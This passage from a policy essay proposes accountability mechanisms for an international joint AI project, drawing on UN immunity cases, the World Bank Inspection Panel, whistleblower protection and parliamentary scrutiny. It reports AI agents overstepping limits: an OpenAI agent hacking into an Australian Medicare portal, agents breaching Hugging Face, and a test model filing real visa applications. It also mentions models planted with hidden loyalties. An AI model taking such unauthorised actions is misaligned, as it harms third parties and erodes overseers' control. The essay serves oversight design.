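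The victims then sued in New York. The 1946 convention that gives the UN its immunity also requires it to provide another way to settle private disputes, and the victims argued that it had not. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN was immune even if it had broken this duty. Later that year, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised and announced a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the victims, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

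The UN had no commercial or military reason to harm anyone in Haiti, and its responsibility was fairly easy to establish because scientists matched the cholera strain to one from Nepal. Someone harmed by a joint AI project might not know which model caused the damage, and the project would hold most of the evidence.

Some international organisations have only limited immunity from lawsuits. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that organisations protected only by the general American statute have the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. The corporation, part of the World Bank Group, had helped finance a power plant in India that local people blamed for damaging their land and fisheries. Those who sued still lost, because lower courts found that the case was not based on conduct in the United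 States. When deciding whether an organisation's immunity is acceptable, the European Court of Human Rights has considered whether the organisation offers a reasonable alternative to a court. It upheld the European Space Agency's immunity in 1999 partly because the agency had an independent appeals board.

An AI treaty could protect the project from seizure and political interference but waive its immunity for people with claims for damage. The project could put money into a compensation fund before it released its first model, so that victims would not depend on later donations. If the project refused to release records relevant to a claim, the tribunal could assume that they supported the victim's case.

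### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over its support for the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. Two or more people who believe a Bank project has harmed them can complain to the panel, whose three members investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies. Members serve a single term and can never work for the Bank afterwards, so they have no reason to favor the Bank in the hope of a job there.

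The panel has had some successes. Its first case concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995. In Uganda, residents complained that workers on a Bank-funded road had sexually abused girls, and the Bank cancelled its funding in 2015. The complainants had no practical way to sue the Bank, but the panel was independent and had to hear them.

The panel can't stop a project or award compensation, and it needs approval from the Bank's board to investigate. It has received well over 150 complaints in three decades and fully investigated only a minority. In 2000, it criticised a plan to resettle tens of thousands of farmers on land in western China that Tibetans and Mongols used. When the board asked for further changes, China withdrew its loan request and decided to pay for the project itself, which ended the panel's influence over it.

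A similar panel would be worth having in a joint AI project, and countries outside the project should be able to complain to it too. It would need more power than the Bank's panel. A road takes years to build, so the Bank's panel can report while there is still time to change the plan, but an AI project can release a model in a day. The AI panel should be able to open an investigation without the board's permission and suspend a release briefly, perhaps for two weeks, while the founders consider its findings.

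### What the Medicare breach shows about disclosure

A 2026 incident tested how quickly an AI developer would tell a government about harm its system had caused. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

On 19 June, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public models. It failed to get private data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. (At first, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from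 Albanese* (2026).)

The delay had several stages:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
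| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Albanese said the delay was far too long and the way OpenAI gave notice was unacceptable. The direct harm was small. The government said the agent had reached no personal information, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, described the data as "not particularly sensitive".

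A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have helped, but less than the figure of nearly three months in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) suggests. If the deadline had run from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. OpenAI found the incident only when it later reviewed billions of agent runs. To shorten the time between a breach and its discovery, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents as they work.

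The government added nine days to the delay. A joint project should therefore name an office in every country to receive incident reports at all hours, and require it to pass them to senior officials by a deadline. Australian officials also weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. Because they had missed the intrusion themselves, they had to start from the company's account of its own mistake.

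*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, proposes requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would also have to preserve specified records and make it easier to trace an agent to its owner, and independent investigators would examine serious cases. The brief cites a breach in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

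GovAI would also test "safe harbour" arrangements, which reduce penalties for developers that report early and candidly. American aviation has had a similar system since the 1970s, in which pilots who report an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Such leniency is worthwhile when people would otherwise stay silent, but it shouldn't protect somebody who planted a hidden loyalty and confessed only when inspectors were about to find it.

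Australia plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government's own review had recommended only that ministers "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out.

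Companies still mostly decide how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic voluntarily reported to the government. An Anthropic model under test could not load a practice copy of a visa form, found the real one on a US government website and filed 20 incomplete applications. But voluntary reports can't show how many other incidents companies have missed or kept quiet.

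The governments that received a joint project's reports would also own the project, a conflict of interest that OpenAI did not have. They might prefer to hide an accident that hurt a country outside the project. If the project's model broke into a Brazilian tax office's computers, the inspectors should warn Brazil and the founders at the same time. This job should go to the inspectors because the director would have reasons to delay the warning.

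The founders also shouldn't rely on one member to inform the rest. Hoefer reports that the White House has put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for AI laboratories to report incidents to the US government. If an American contractor reported only through that process, the eight other founders would learn only what Washington chose to tell them. The treaty should require the contractor to notify every founder directly.

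Public reports can wait a little longer, since they could reveal a security flaw before anyone has fixed it. But the delay needs a limit, perhaps 30 days, which only the inspectors could extend.

### Whistleblowers

Staff may notice a plot long before an auditor does. They are also vulnerable to retaliation, and an international organisation's immunity can make this worse, since its employees usually can't sue it in an ordinary employment court.

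In 2014, Anders Kompass, a senior UN human rights official, gave French authorities a confidential UN report on the sexual abuse of children by French soldiers in the Central African Republic. The UN suspended him in 2015 and investigated him for leaking it. Investigators cleared him, but he resigned in 2016, complaining that nobody had been held to account. An engineer on a joint AI project who knew about his case might reasonably decide not to report wrongdoing.

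National protections aren't reliable either. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee also found that Britain has no mandatory incident reporting and no independent verification of safety claims.

A joint project's treaty should give staff a legal right to take any secret to the cleared inspectors, whatever their contracts say. MAGIC's staff could go to prison for revealing secrets, so its treaty would need an explicit exception. If the inspectors did nothing within 30 days, the employee could go to a committee of security-cleared parliamentarians. The protection wouldn't cover publishing model weights or attack methods, because exposing a coup doesn't require it. Employees who lost their jobs or visas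 after reporting could receive several years' pay and the right to live in another member country.

Human staff will become a weaker check on plots by insiders as AI takes over more of the project's work, because fewer people will be able to notice a plot. The project could keep a minimum number of human engineers, from several countries, on every important training run. That would slow the project somewhat, but plotters would have to deceive or recruit more people.

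### Parliaments and the choice of auditors

National parliaments can question the ministers who sit on the project's board, and their questions sometimes reveal facts that a government hasn't volunteered. Australia's government has not published its full review of the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The public knows the detailed timeline because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and a minister then had to table it.

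Each member's parliament can see only its own government's papers, so the parliaments would oversee the project better together. The European Union's police agency, Europol, has had a joint scrutiny group of national and European parliamentarians since 2017. The group can question Europol's director and ask for documents, but it can't give the agency orders. An AI project could create a similar group and let it summon the contractor's executives as well as the project's director. Small countries would benefit most, because their parliaments have few experts.

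These safeguards help little if the project's leaders choose their own inspectors. In the European laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose, the member states would choose the first members of both expert boards. Those members would therefore be less free to expose the governments that chose them than to expose a bad director.

MacAskill's draft would cause a more serious problem. Its list of major decisions doesn't include appointing auditors or setting their budget, so both would be ordinary decisions, which the United States could make alone with its 52% of the votes. The allies might therefore rely on auditors chosen by Washington to enforce even a strong rule against a model loyal to Washington.

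The United Nations' financial audits are a better example. The General Assembly appoints the heads of three countries' national audit offices, none of whom runs the UN, to a Board of Auditors that examines its accounts. An AI project could let each of the nine founders appoint one chief inspector for a single term. Any three inspectors could open an investigation, so the United States and its closest partners could not block one by outvoting the others. Countries outside the project could appoint two more inspectors, since the founders might all agree to hide something from the rest of the world. The treaty should fix the inspectors' budget for several years at a time, so that a majority couldn't cut it to punish them for an unwelcome report.

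The inspectors would still need a way to respond if the director refused to let them in. They should be free to announce the refusal publicly without anyone's permission. The treaty could also require the founders to stop renewing the chip licences if the inspectors had been shut out for more than a day, so that the computers would stop if the director kept refusing.
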